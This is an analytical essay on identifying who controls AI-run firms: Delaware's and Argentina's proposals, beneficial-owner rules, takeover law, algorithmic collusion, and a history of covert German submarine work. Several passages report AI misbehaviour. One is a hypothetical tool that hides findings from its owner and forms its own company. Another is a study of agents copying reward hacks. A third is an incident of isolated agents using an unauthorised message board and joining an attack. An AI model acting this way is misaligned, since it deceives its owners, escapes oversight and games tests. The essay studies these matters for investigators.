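The shell company experiments support LoPucki's point about governments' ignorance. His prediction about crime is weaker because it depends on the AI system's goals. A system designed to keep its business running could still be deterred by the threat of losing its money or servers, even if it cannot go to prison. Delaware and Argentina now provide a partial test of his claim about competition between governments.

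### When one tool creates another

A founder's withdrawal is deliberate, but a firm could also lose its link to an owner by accident. Fagan's example is an automated newsletter that collects stories, bills its subscribers and pays its own costs. If the record of its owner disappeared, the newsletter would keep coming out.

Fagan also considers AI agents that create other agents without anyone telling them to. In his main example, Parent, Inc. builds a tool, Orphan AI, that searches patent databases for inventions that could connect existing ones, and tells it to generate profit. Without Parent's knowledge, the tool sets up a company, Orphan, Inc., which sells medical diagnostic software based on discoveries the tool never reported to Parent. Fagan accepts that current law would bar Orphan, Inc., and asks who would own it if the law changed.

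The economist Tyler Cowen has suggested that nobody owns an agent that comes into being this way. Fagan disagrees, citing accession, an old rule of property law under which the owner of a thing also owns whatever is prominently connected to it. A newborn calf, for example, belongs to the owner of the cow. By the same reasoning, Parent would own Orphan, Inc. and its profits, even though nobody at Parent knew the company existed.

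If nobody can trace an AI system to its creator, Fagan would assign ownership based on where it runs. A party with exclusive use of the server would own the system. On a shared cloud service, the first party to gain decrypted access and take custody would own it. Governments or charities could pay bounties for capturing systems that are not worth owning.

Fagan mainly wants someone to pay the taxes and answer for the harm, and accession suits that purpose. It is less useful for warning, because investigators must trace the chain before they can name an owner, and that owner may never have given an order. The rule for untraceable systems could even reward the wrong people. If an ownerless system were running forty warehouses, a criminal group might be the first to break into it and would then be its lawful owner.

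### The Delaware and Argentine proposals

The Delaware House of Representatives' draft *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2 June 2026) would create a legal form for AI-run firms, the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC). An AI agent would be the company's "manager" and conduct its business. Its single member would own it and could dissolve it at any time. An AIC that lost its member would dissolve, so nobody could use this form for Bayern's scheme.

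Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez describe the member as a person or an entity. But AICs would exist only in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial with some rules relaxed. Applicants must be entities organised under Delaware law, and the draft's definition of an entity excludes individuals, so during the trial the owner on record would always be another Delaware company. The draft does not require the application form to cover that company's beneficial owners, though the committee in charge may ask who they are. Since March 2025, companies formed in the United States have not had to report their beneficial owners to the federal government.

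One AIC may not be the member of another. The draft does not expressly stop an AIC from owning an ordinary LLC that becomes the member of a second AIC, but the committee could refuse the application.

The member must keep the company adequately capitalised. If $A$ is the company's assets, $L$ its liabilities (including ones that may arise later from past events), $C$ its cash and near-cash, and $M$ a minimum that Delaware's Secretary of State sets, two of the conditions are

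$$A>L+M \qquad\text{and}\qquad C\ge M.$$

If the minimum were \$100,000, an AIC with \$400,000 of liabilities would need more than \$500,000 in assets, including at least \$100,000 in cash. The company must also be able to pay its debts on time and have enough capital for its line of business.

If the company meets these conditions, the member generally does not have to pay for harm the company causes. The member loses this protection if it used the company for fraud or wilful lawbreaking, or allowed business that it knew or should have known was outside the company's stated purpose. An AIC could therefore pass the test one day and cause \$50 million of damage the next, and the victims might recover only what the company has. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, calls this protection excessively generous, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents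 run companies* (2026).

The activity log is the most useful part of the draft for attribution. The agent and the member must each document every action they take in a signed record. For the sandbox, "record" includes everything the agent receives as input, and the member must keep business records of the trial for at least two years after it ends. If a hidden controller sent the agent instructions, the records should include them. Anything the controller trained into the agent earlier would be harder to find.

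State officials could inspect these records and share them with federal agencies and foreign regulators, but what they collect would be exempt from public disclosure. The public would see a certificate listing the company's name (which must include "AIC" or the full phrase it stands for), its member, its purpose and a statement that an AI agent runs it. The certificate may not identify the AI model. A summary of the agent's abilities and training would go into the operating agreement, which the company would not have to file.

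The sandbox would last 30 months and each trial at most 24. AICs could trade only with other entities and could not engage in banking. Spotlight Delaware reports that applicants could ask for exemption from any state regulation or licensing requirement, though under the draft the agency responsible for a rule could refuse. Applicants would have to swear that they can terminate their agent, and officials could suspend a trial and order the company dissolved.

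Quinn reports that on 19 November 2026 the proposal was still a draft and had not been introduced in the state legislature. On 26 October James Comer, chairman of the U.S. House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor in a letter for documents on safety assessments and the industry's involvement. He warned that his investigation could lead to federal limits on what states do with AI. TechSpot expects the bill to come before legislators in 2027.

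Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that a legal identity makes an AI agent's conduct "visible, traceable, and accountable", and that without one the business will move offshore. Both have a stake in the plan, since Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State and Nay's company, Norm Ai, leads the partnership developing it. Their argument is reasonable for firms that apply for the legal identity. But someone hiding a buildup could put an AI agent in charge of an ordinary LLC with a nominee director, and so avoid the plan's requirements for a log, a committee and a label.

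Argentina's president, Javier Milei, sent Congress a broader bill in May 2026. It would replace the company law in force since 1972 and create "non-human corporations", which AI agents or robots would operate and which could have no human shareholders. According to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026), Milei considers limited liability a precondition for businesses whose AI systems use their own judgement in unpredictable settings, and compares it to the founding of the Dutch East India Company in 1602.

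Argentina's bill on AI-run companies was before Congress as of July 2026. Even its most autonomous format, which records the company on a blockchain, requires humans in two roles (Stanciuc 2026, *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans*). A legal representative handles any act that requires a person's signature, and a promoter has unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation. The promoter's liability ensures that somebody answers for the launch, but neither role has to go to the party that sets the AI's goals. Milei also says that companies must disclose their ultimate beneficial owners, which is hard to apply to a company with no shareholders.

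Both proposals partly fit LoPucki's prediction. Delaware gets about a third of its revenue from corporate taxes and fees, and according to TechSpot, Patibanda-Sanchez has pointed to the fees AICs could bring in. But neither government has yet offered a company for which nobody is responsible.

### Where the beneficial-owner definition stops working

In his ACAMS Today column *AI, human accountability and company ownership* (2025), Andres Knobel of the Tax Justice Network uses a shoe-selling business to present six cases, ordered by how far humans are from the business. The fifth case has two versions, which give different results under the EU's definition of a beneficial owner.

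| Case | Who is behind the shoe business | Does the definition give a name? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An artisan with no company | Not needed |
| 2 | A person who owns and runs a company | Yes, the legal owner |
| 3 | A person whose company owns the company | Yes, one step up |
| 4 | A person behind offshore layers, trusts and corporate directors | Yes, but the person is hard to find |
| 5a | A person who uses AI to design such a scheme, with false identities | Yes, but the person is harder still to find |
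| 5b | A person who asks an AI agent to design an appealing shoe, after which the agent sets up a company to sell it | Only if the person can still control the company |
| 6 | Nobody | No |

In case 5b the agent decides that sales are the best proof of an appealing shoe. It impersonates a human to form the company, so the shares are in the name of someone who does not exist, and no one meets the ownership test. Under the control test, someone who still has the agent's login and can give it new instructions is the beneficial owner, perhaps without knowing it. If that person loses the login, or the agent moves to a server they cannot reach, no one meets either test, and the definition fails before the last rung of the ladder.

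A court that accepted Fagan's accession rule could still declare the person the owner. That person could then be taxed or sued, but couldn't stop the company. The EU's fallback of listing senior managers also fails, because this company has no human senior managers.

Knobel thinks that humanless companies may already exist without anyone having checked, but he gives no example. The steps are plausible. He notes that EU countries must let people form private limited companies online, and that in Estonia this takes less than two hours. An agent could submit a fabricated passport image, buy a shelf company or hire a nominee. Britain's new identity checks should make the first of these harder, and the last brings a human back in, if only on paper. (Knobel's own remedy is to require an accountable human in every company.)

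A more common problem arises in cases 2 to 4. The definition gives the correct name there whether or not an AI agent makes all the decisions, so the register can be accurate without identifying who directs the firm.

### Control that changes hands without a filing

Control of an ordinary firm could pass from people to an AI system in three ways. In an explicit handoff, the board openly puts the system in charge. In an unintentional takeover, the system gains control against the wishes of the people who run the firm, for example by obtaining the passwords to the firm's accounts. In an implicit handoff, everyone keeps their title, but the managers approve the system's proposals without seriously checking them, and eventually the system is in effect making the decisions.

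An explicit handoff leaves a board resolution or, in Delaware's scheme, a certificate. A takeover may leave no document, but its victims have a reason to complain if they notice. An implicit handoff leaves no document and has no such victims, since customers get the same service, staff get their wages and investors get their dividends. It has no particular date, and the firm has nothing to report to a register because its ownership has not changed.

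An implicit handoff may also be lawful. Fagan argues that directors should be allowed to rely on algorithms in good faith, as they may already rely on honest human subordinates. Nobody expects an accountant to redo a calculator's sums by hand. As AI systems overtake human specialists, he thinks, a director's supervision could shrink to checking that the software is up to date. Directors could arrive at an implicit handoff through a series of reasonable steps.

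Even the people involved may not know how much control has passed to the agent. Suppose the mechanic's shop has grown into a chain, and she approves 400 of her agent's proposals in an eight-hour day, or one every 72 seconds. She rejects one in 500. The agent may be very good, or she may have stopped reading. A colleague could find out by slipping in ten bad proposals. If she is reading and normally catches nine errors in ten, she would almost certainly reject some of them, but if she has stopped reading, she would approve all ten. An outsider cannot run this test and sees only that a human signed every order.

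An implicit handoff in one repair chain is no threat to anyone, but similar handoffs in many firms at once would matter more, especially if the firms used the same AI model.

### Can the owner always dismiss the AI?

The owner usually has the legal power to dismiss the AI. Under the Delaware House of Representatives draft, the member can dissolve the company at any time. If the company loses its agent, the member runs it and must appoint another agent within 30 days. The owner of a shop like Andon Market can probably dismiss the AI in practice too, because the startup presumably controls the accounts and the software.

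But an owner must notice that something is wrong before using this power. After an implicit handoff, most of what the owner knows about the firm may come from the agent's own reports. The owner also needs a replacement for the agent. A member that is a shell company has no staff who could run forty warehouses for a month. If the new agent runs on the same model as the old one, it may make much the same decisions.

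An owner who dismisses an agent also has to be able to take control from it. GigaMedia had the right to remove the head of its Chinese games business but still lost control, because he kept the company seals. An agent that held the only passwords to a firm's bank accounts and machines would be in a similar position. An owner can prevent this by keeping separate access, but must set it up before a dispute begins.

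Finally, the owner has to want to replace the agent. Suppose that replacing it would cost \$1 million in lost business, and that the owner would lose a \$5 million stake if the agent was doing something dangerous. An owner who cares only about money will act when the chance of danger is above 20%. If the danger also includes \$100 million of damage to other people, replacing the agent is worthwhile for everyone taken together at any chance above about 1%. Limited liability creates this difference. Delaware's exceptions for fraud, lawbreaking and business outside the stated purpose would reduce it, since an owner who ignored clear signs of danger could have to pay.

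An owner's power to dismiss the AI agent running a firm is still useful to outsiders when the owner is honest. A government worried about such a firm can call the owner, who may be just as alarmed and can shut the firm down. But if the owner on record is a nominee, whoever pays the nominee decides whether to dismiss the agent, and that party may also have given the agent its goals.

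## When separate firms act as one

Suppose an investigator has identified an honest, named owner for each of the forty firms that bought robots. In one week in March, all forty order the same replacement motors. The investigator should count their capacity as one holding if the firms are following a single plan, but as forty small holdings if their managers just happened to read the same report of a coming shortage.

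### Five explanations for matching orders

Under common ownership, the same investors hold shares in several firms. Large index funds own part of most big listed companies, for example, and leave the daily running of each to its managers. (If one person controls two firms, they form a single group and the investigator can simply add them together.)

Firms or owners act in concert when they follow a shared plan, which may be unspoken. Explicit collusion is the special case in which firms that ought to compete communicate and agree not to compete, for example by fixing prices or dividing up customers.

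Firms can behave in parallel without agreement when each decides for itself but they all face the same conditions, or when each anticipates how the others will react. Firms may also behave alike because they run on the same AI model, with or without a shared plan.

| Explanation | What the firms share | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Common ownership | Investors | The same names on several share registers |
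| Acting in concert | A plan | One firm gives up profit to help another, or acts on something only the other knew |
| Explicit collusion | An agreement not to compete | Messages, meetings or payments that record the deal |
| Parallel behaviour | Conditions, or expectations about each other | The match disappears after allowing for prices and news that everyone can see |
| Common model | An AI model | The match weakens when one firm changes its model |

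The forty firms could have a shareholder in common, run on the same model and also follow a plan, so finding one link does not rule out the others.

### How takeover law tests for a shared plan

Takeover regulators need a workable test for acting in concert, because investors who secretly cooperate could take over a company without paying its other shareholders for control. The UK Takeover Panel's *Instrument 2022/6* (2022) defines people acting in concert as those who cooperate under "an agreement or understanding (whether formal or informal)" to gain or consolidate control of a company, or to defeat a bid for one. The EU Takeover Directive's *Article 2 Definitions* similarly accepts an agreement that is "either express or tacit".

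A&O Shearman's *UK Takeover Panel extends concert party rules to funds and their investors* explains that people who act in concert and together acquire 30% of a company may have to make a cash offer to all the other shareholders. Four investors with 8% each hold 32% between them, so if the Panel decides they are acting in concert, they may have to offer to buy the other 68%.

An informal understanding leaves little evidence, so the Panel presumes that certain people act in concert unless they can show otherwise. The presumptions cover a company and its directors, a person and their close relatives, and two companies if one has an interest of 30% or more in the other's equity. That threshold was 20% until 2023 (HSF Kramer, *Changes to the Takeover Code*, 2023).

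The Panel also treats 30% of the votes as control, and it does not reduce that control at each step in a chain of ownership. In the earlier example of a person with 40% of a company that holds 40% of a plant, the Panel would presume that all three act together.

Another rule fits AI-run firms well. If a client gives an independent fund manager absolute discretion over its shares, the Panel treats the manager, rather than the client, as having the interest in them. By the same logic, if forty owners each gave the same AI service absolute discretion over a warehouse, an observer would attribute all forty warehouses to whoever directs the service.

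The takeover test would not apply to the forty robot buyers, because it concerns control of companies and they are buying machines. The presumptions also don't cover firms that share only a software supplier. A security agency could still borrow the method and treat firms with the same directors or close family ties as one until they show otherwise. This would burden many innocent families and still miss unrelated nominees.

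### What a map of shareholdings can establish

The best-known attempt to measure control across the world economy used only shareholdings. *The network of global corporate control* (Vitali, Glattfelder and Battiston, 2011) started with 43,060 transnational companies in a 2007 database and traced every recorded ownership link leading to or from them. The network had about 600,000 companies and shareholders, connected by about a million links.

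They then calculated how much economic value each shareholder controlled. If $C_{ij}$ is shareholder $i$'s control over firm $j$, and $v_j$ is the firm's value, measured by its revenue, then $i$'s network control is

$$c_i=\sum_j C_{ij}v_j+\sum_j C_{ij}c_j.$$

The first sum covers firms that $i$ controls directly, and the second covers whatever those firms control in turn. In the simplest version, a majority shareholder has full control ($C_{ij}=1$) and everyone else has none. Suppose a person owns 60% of a firm with revenue of \$10 million, which owns 55% of another with revenue of \$20 million. The person's ownership corresponds to \$12.6 million of revenue (\$6 million plus \$6.6 million), but their network control is \$30 million. The formula overstates control where firms own each other in loops, so Vitali and colleagues developed a correction.

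"The Network of Global Corporate Control" (2011) reports that 737 shareholders held 80% of the control over the value of all transnational companies. A core of 147 companies, three-quarters of them financial, held nearly 40% of the control and had almost full control over itself. Control was also concentrated under two other methods of inferring it from shareholdings, both of which assign some control to minority owners.

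The main criticism is that a bank or fund manager may hold shares without trying to direct anyone. Vitali and colleagues acknowledge this argument, cite evidence against it, and maintain that the top holders are at least in a position to exert considerable control. But they state that no study had shown whether the core had ever acted as a bloc, so their nickname for it, a "super-entity", suggests more unity than they established. Firms that own most of each other could share a strategy, or their managers could just be protected from outside shareholders, as in the circular ownership example.

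The map shows which firms have a common owner and where a shared plan would be easy to organise. It could not detect a plan among firms with separate owners on record, such as forty robot buyers each registered to a different nominee.

### Prices that stay high without an agreement

Economists have studied parallel behaviour most closely in pricing. Suppose two firms each earn \$10,000 a week at a high price. A firm that undercuts the other earns \$16,000 for one week. If the other then cuts its own price and both earn \$5,000 a week for the next three weeks, the firm that undercut gains \$6,000 in the first week and loses \$15,000 over the next three. Each firm can work this out alone and keep its price high.

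*Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025) uses the economist Joseph Harrington's definition, in which firms collude if their strategies reward a rival for keeping prices up and punish it for undercutting. Firms can meet this definition without communicating, so it includes some of what the table above calls parallel behaviour. Researchers test for collusion by forcing one seller to cut its price and watching whether the other retaliates. If it doesn't, the high prices have some other cause.

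*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) showed that simple learning programs could arrive at collusive strategies by themselves. The programs used Q-learning, a method of trying actions and gradually favouring the more profitable ones. They consistently learned to charge more than firms in competition would, without exchanging messages. When one program undercut the other, the other punished it by lowering its own price for a limited time, and prices then gradually recovered.

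The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), Assad, Clark and colleagues used sudden changes in how each station set its prices to infer which stations had adopted the software. In a 2020 working paper version, they estimated that adoption raised margins by 9% at stations with local competitors and had no such effect at stations without any. In markets with two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted the software, but rose by 28% if both did.

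Better demand forecasting does not easily explain this pattern, because it should also help a station that adopts the software alone. A change in a station's pricing does not show who supplied its software, but Harrington (2024) reports that many German stations adopted software from one company, a2i Systems. The rise in margins could therefore come from separate programs learning to avoid price wars, from a common supplier, or from both.

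Language models can produce similar results without a long training period. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two agents set prices for 300 periods and told them to maximise long-run profit. The instructions did not mention collusion or reveal that the competitor was also a computer. Prices rose above the competitive level in the main experiment, which used GPT-4, and again in later tests with GPT-5.2. Some agents were also told that a lower price usually sells more, while others were reminded to pursue profit. The first group charged less than the second, but still more than the competitive price.

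Fish and colleagues also reset some runs to an earlier point and replaced an agent's written plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, which nobody could do to a human manager. The agent then set substantially higher prices, which is direct evidence that concern about retaliation helped keep prices up.

More recent papers reach different conclusions about whether using different agents reduces collusion. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that pairs of similar, patient agents keep prices high and that differences between agents weaken this effect, although a difference in model size alone does not. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) compares models from several developers and reports that the tendency to collude is a property of each model, so mixing models does not by itself reduce it. These results are compatible if differences in patience matter more than differences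 in developer.

In the *Fragility* experiments, a plain instruction not to collude brought prices down almost to cost. An investigator could therefore learn a good deal from an agent's instructions, but *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) cautions that the outcome also depends on how each seller deploys its agent and how its rivals behave.

Manufacturers choose quantities as well as prices. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents decided how much of several products to make, and they divided the market between them. Two separate agents running robot manufacturers could likewise specialise, one in arms and the other in legs, because it is profitable, even though this may look like a division of labour under a single director.

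### Batteries with different owners and the same software

In *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition*, Eschenbaum (2026) studied a real market in which firms with different owners use the same software. Owners of large batteries in Australia buy electricity when it is cheap and sell it in the evening, in an auction held every five minutes. They set goals and limits, and software writes the bids. Two products, Tesla Autobidder and Fluence Mosaic, run two-thirds of the battery capacity for which Eschenbaum could identify the software.

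Batteries on the same software tended to raise and lower their bids together, as one would expect if the software gave every customer the same forecast and then served each one separately. In July 2025, new rules made public how much energy the batteries had stored, and this better information made independent firms look more coordinated because their bids began to move together even more closely.

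To find out whether the software also protected other customers' profits, Eschenbaum recalculated the auctions as if one battery had offered more power. Suppose this would have earned its owner an extra \$100 but, by lowering the market price, cost other batteries on the same software \$150. An owner interested only in its own profit would sell. If $\lambda$ is the weight that a bidder gives to the other batteries' profits, holding back makes sense only if

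$$100-150\lambda\le 0,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \lambda\ge\tfrac{2}{3}.$$

The estimate from the real bids was close to 1, so the batteries bid as if the other customers' profits counted as much as their owners' profits. This happened in the evening peak, and only where one software provider had more than about 30% of the battery capacity bidding near the market price. Eschenbaum also tried 500 comparison groups of similar batteries on different software, and none explained the behaviour as well.

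The cost to consumers was modest, at about \$5.5 million a year. An analyst with perfect ownership records would have counted these batteries as independent competitors, which matters more for attribution than the cost. The study shows that software can make separately owned assets behave like a single holding, and that the software provider's customer list would be more useful than the share register for finding them. It does not show that the owners agreed to anything, or that anyone at Tesla or Fluence intended the effect.

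### AI agents that communicate or copy each other

AI agents may also coordinate through channels nobody gave them. In July 2026 the AI developer OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of agents it meant to keep isolated. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them used an unauthorised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files within a week. About 700 later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

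These agents acted in concert by any reasonable standard. They assigned each other work, and some risked failing their own task to gather information for the group. They also largely shared a common model. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) attributes most of the activity to one unreleased OpenAI model and roughly 5% to another, GPT-5.6 Sol.

The incident is poor evidence of what agents in separate firms would do. All the agents ran on one company's systems and wanted to pass the same test, so they gave up little by helping each other. Agents that work for rival firms have separate computers and opposing interests. But the incident shows that investigators should not assume agents are independent just because their owners set up no way for them to communicate. METR had the agents' messages and about 1,300 records of their actions and reasoning, whereas outsiders watching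 forty firms would see only orders and deliveries.

Agents can also behave alike without any plan, by copying work they can see. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that only a forbidden trick could pass. Among agents working alone, 7% cheated, compared with 94% of agents in teams that saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted.

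Vaid then built networks of 256 agents in which each could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheat in each network. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of all agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three more rounds. Warnings from honest agents held it to 12%.

How far the cheating spread depended on the model and the task. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments, and when the networks moved on to a second problem, every agent followed the rule. All the tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Firms rarely show each other their internal work, so the closest commercial parallel would be copying something public, such as a price or a product. The experiments involved no firms, owners or profits, and they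 do not measure how often such copying happens in business.

### Two firms and the price of copper

Now suppose an investigator has monthly figures for the motors that two of the forty firms order, and the two series have a correlation of 0.6. (A correlation of 1 means that they rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.) Motors contain a lot of copper, so both firms might simply be reacting to its price. If $r_{12}$ is the correlation between the firms' orders, and $r_{1c}$ and $r_{2c}$ are their correlations with the copper price, the correlation left after removing the price is

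$$r_{12\cdot c}=\frac{r_{12}-r_{1c}r_{2c}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{1c}^2)(1-r_{2c}^2)}}.$$

If each firm's orders correlate with the copper price at 0.75, the price alone would produce a correlation of $0.75^2=0.5625$ between them. Almost nothing is left:

$$\frac{0.6-0.5625}{1-0.5625}\approx 0.09.$$

If each correlates with the price at only 0.3, copper explains little of the match:

$$\frac{0.6-0.09}{1-0.09}\approx 0.56.$$

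The same 0.6 is therefore unremarkable in one case and worth investigating in the other. Both results are imprecise. With three years of monthly orders, and assuming the months are independent, the 95% range is about 0.28 to 0.75 for the 0.56 result and about −0.26 to 0.41 for the 0.09 result, so a moderate link is still possible in the latter case.

Comparing leftover correlations in this way is a standard method of screening for cartels. But when two firms use the same AI model, even a correlation as high as 0.56 would not establish a shared plan. The model reads public news about freight rates, strikes and new tariffs, and recommends how many motors to order. Suppose that, after removing the effect of the copper price, each firm's orders correlate at 0.75 with the model's reading of this news, and the rest of the variation in their orders is independent. The two firms' orders would then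 correlate at $0.75^2$, or 0.56, even if neither firm knew the other existed.

How closely copies of one model agree depends on what the researcher measures. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of 0.68 between the errors of copies of one model on questions with two possible answers. Ten copies provided about as much information as 1.4 independent forecasters, and forty provided hardly any more. The correlation between different models' errors was lower, at 0.40. But *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from three companies, so even firms using different models may act alike.

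Those high figures come from raw errors. A hard question makes every model more likely to be wrong, much as a fall in the copper price makes every firm more likely to buy. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) removed the effect of such public influences before measuring correlations between agents in simulated auctions with twenty models. Two agents on the same model then had a correlation of only 0.053, and agents on different models had almost none. Removing only some of the public information left a same-model correlation of 0.110.

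By that standard, 0.56 would be far too high for a common model alone to explain if the investigator had removed every public influence, but in the copper example the investigator has removed only one price. A sensible next step would be to run the same model on each month's public news and remove the influence of its recommendations too. If each firm's remaining orders correlate at 0.75 with these recommendations, the correlation between the firms falls to about zero. If they correlate at 0.3, about 0.52 remains and the common model is a poor explanation. The investigator would not know the firms' private instructions to their agents, though, so the rerun would reproduce the agents' decisions imperfectly.

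### Evidence that would point to a plan

Another test is possible when one firm switches to a different developer's model. If the firms' orders then stop matching, the shared model was probably responsible. If they still match, a plan becomes only somewhat more likely, because different models can respond to the same news in similar ways.

A firm reacting to another's secrets would be stronger evidence of a link. Suppose a machine breaks down at one firm, which tells nobody, and another firm orders the spare part the next morning. Two copies of a model with separate information could only do this by coincidence. The link might still be a software provider that pools its customers' data, so the investigator would need to find out who can use that pool to direct the firms.

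If a firm repeatedly makes sacrifices for a supposed competitor, such as leaving it cheap motors, that is also strong evidence that the two are acting as one, because the firm is treating the competitor's success as its own. Software can produce this behaviour without the owners' knowledge, as the Australian batteries show. Even then, the firms' combined capacity should count as a single holding for the purpose of warning, because whoever controls the software may be able to direct all of it.

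Messages between firms or common instructions would show that the firms are acting as one, but finding them usually requires access to the firms' records. Correlations in the firms' behavior can help an investigator decide whose records to ask for, as long as the investigator accounts for the number of comparisons. Forty firms form 780 pairs, so a test that wrongly flags 5% of unconnected pairs would flag about 39 pairs even if none were connected.

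A careful planner could also avoid matching orders. One firm might buy motors, another batteries and a third empty warehouses, each in a different month. Their orders would show little correlation, so an investigator would do better to check whether the quantities fit together, for example whether the motors and batteries would equip the same number of robots.

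## German rearmament through foreign companies, 1919 to 1935

After the First World War, the German navy continued a forbidden submarine programme through a Dutch company and shipyards in Japan, the Netherlands, Spain and Finland. The army and the arms maker Krupp made similar arrangements in Sweden and the Soviet Union. The evidence is unusually good because German officers wrote secret histories of what they had done, which Allied prosecutors later captured.

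*The fight of the Navy against Versailles 1919* (Schuessler, 1937) is an insider's account. An officer of that name ran the navy's budget department until 1934 and had wide powers over its secret money. In the preface, which a prosecutor read out at Nuremberg (PHDN, 1945), Schuessler sets out to honour men whose work few people knew about, so he had reason to exaggerate. Admiral Erich Raeder, who commanded the navy from 1928 and was on trial for his life, had reason to play everything down. The facts on which the two agree are therefore fairly safe.

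### The limits and the inspectors

The Treaty of Versailles (1919) limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned tanks and military aircraft. Only Allied-approved factories could make arms, and every other place that made, stored or designed them had to close. The navy could have 15,000 men, six battleships, six light cruisers, 12 destroyers, 12 torpedo boats and no submarines (US State Department, *Section II.—Naval clauses (Art. 181 to 197)*). Article 191 also forbade Germany to build or acquire submarines for commercial use.

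Allied control commissions checked compliance inside Germany, with separate bodies for the army, navy and air force. The army commission reached Krupp's works in Essen in May 1920. Krupp later reported that about 10,000 machines, furnaces, cranes and other large items had been destroyed there under the commission's supervision, along with more than 800,000 gauges and tools. In September and October 1924, inspectors made over 800 visits in six weeks. A German army liaison office obstructed them where it could, and staff at many sites knew in advance that they were coming. Inspectors also lost time on rumours, including one that baby carriages could be reassembled as machine guns.

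They were not easily fooled, though. Raeder testified in the record of the International Military Tribunal (1948) that a British officer leaving Kiel in 1925 told his German counterparts: "You did not say a single word of truth". According to Raeder, the officer then thanked them for putting it so skilfully that he could accept it. (Raeder told this story to show how minor the breaches were.)

Counting also worked reasonably well for large ships. According to a defence affidavit in the trial record on Project Gutenberg, Germany built only three of the eight armoured ships it was allowed, including reserves, and 12 of the 32 destroyers and torpedo boats. The navy did hide smaller items. A list of breaches from September 1933 includes 3,675 mines, against a limit of 1,665. Even a perfect count inside Germany in 1930 would have shown a fleet below its limits, no submarines and too many mines.

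### The Dutch submarine office

Germaniawerft, Krupp's shipyard in Kiel, sold submarine plans to Japan in 1920 with the German Admiralty's approval, according to the prosecution's opening statement in the Nuremberg Trials Project's *Transcript for NMT 10* (1947). The statement gives only the prosecution's case against Krupp's managers, and the judges later dismissed the charges of aggressive war, but most of what follows comes from German documents it quotes. The Kawasaki shipyard built the boats under Hans Techel, Germaniawerft's chief submarine designer, and a German naval officer took part in the boats' trials.

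In July 1922 three German shipyards, Germaniawerft, AG Weser and AG Vulcan, founded a Dutch company called the Ingenieurskantoor voor Scheepsbouw (IvS), or engineering office for shipbuilding. A Krupp memorandum from shortly before gives its purpose as "the preservation and further implementation of German U-boat experiences" and makes clear that the link to Krupp had to stay secret. For its first three years the company was Dutch only on paper, since its managers worked in Kiel. In 1925, after some legal formalities with the Dutch government were settled, eleven of them moved to an office in The Hague. Techel was the technical director.

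The navy approved the plan from the start. The affidavit dates the navy's interest in the company to 1922, and the navy funded it regularly from 1925. The navy wanted to keep a team of submarine designers together and in practice by having them work for foreign customers.

The company designed a series of submarines for other countries. A Rotterdam shipyard built two for Turkey in 1927, both updated versions of a German submarine from the war. A yard in Cádiz produced a larger boat, the E-1, in 1930. It was nominally for the Spanish navy, but Scherff's *History of the German Navy 1919-1939*, a captured outline of another official history, lists the work in Spain as the German navy's first submarine construction since the war. A Finnish yard built three medium-sized boats and a 250-ton one, which Scherff calls a specimen. German crews trained in Spain and Finland.

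| Step | Legal owner | Who paid | Who directed the work | What an outsider could see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans for Japan, 1920 | Japanese navy | Japan | Kawasaki, with German supervisors | German engineers at a Japanese yard |
| Dutch office, from 1922 | Three German shipyards | The yards, then also the German navy | The yards and the navy | A Dutch firm with German designers |
| Two boats for Turkey, 1927 | Turkish navy | Turkey | The Dutch office | An export order that Dutch newspapers reported |
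| E-1 in Spain, 1930 | Its Spanish builder, then Turkey | Largely the German navy | The Dutch office and the navy | A Spanish yard building a submarine for Spain |
| 250-ton boat in Finland, by 1933 | Finnish navy, after the German trials | Largely the German navy | The Dutch office and the navy | A small submarine at a Finnish yard |
| Parts for German boats, 1933–35 | German navy and its suppliers | German navy | German navy | Very little |

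For most of this period the submarines were openly visible. An observer counting them by country would have correctly credited two to Turkey and several to Finland, which owned them. Germany's interest was in the designs, trial results and trained people, which a count of ships does not include.

The staff were the best clue to the Dutch office's German connection. An Auckland Star article of December 1939, on Papers Past, describes the office as outwardly Dutch but full of German naval architects, and names Techel as the presiding genius. He had run submarine design at Germaniawerft, as was well known in the trade. Anyone who asked who worked at the office, and where they had worked before, could have guessed at the connection without seeing a share register.

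### From the Dutch designs to German submarines

The Finnish 250-ton boat became the prototype of the German Type II, a small coastal submarine. The E-1 led to the Type I and, with the larger Finnish boats, contributed to the Type VII, the main German submarine of the Second World War. According to NavWeaps, a naval history site, the German types were developed in the early 1930s under a cover project for engine-test boats, so the Dutch office supplied tested models and experience that others turned into the final designs.

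Germany announced on 16 March 1935 that it would no longer observe the military limits. Its first submarine entered service on 29 June, and by 1 October it had twelve, or one every eight or nine days. Shipyards could not have worked that fast without parts made in advance. The navy's 1933 list of its breaches includes submarine parts, with the note "Difficult to detect. If necessary can be denied." Raeder, who commanded the navy, accepted at Nuremberg that suppliers had begun making parts earlier.

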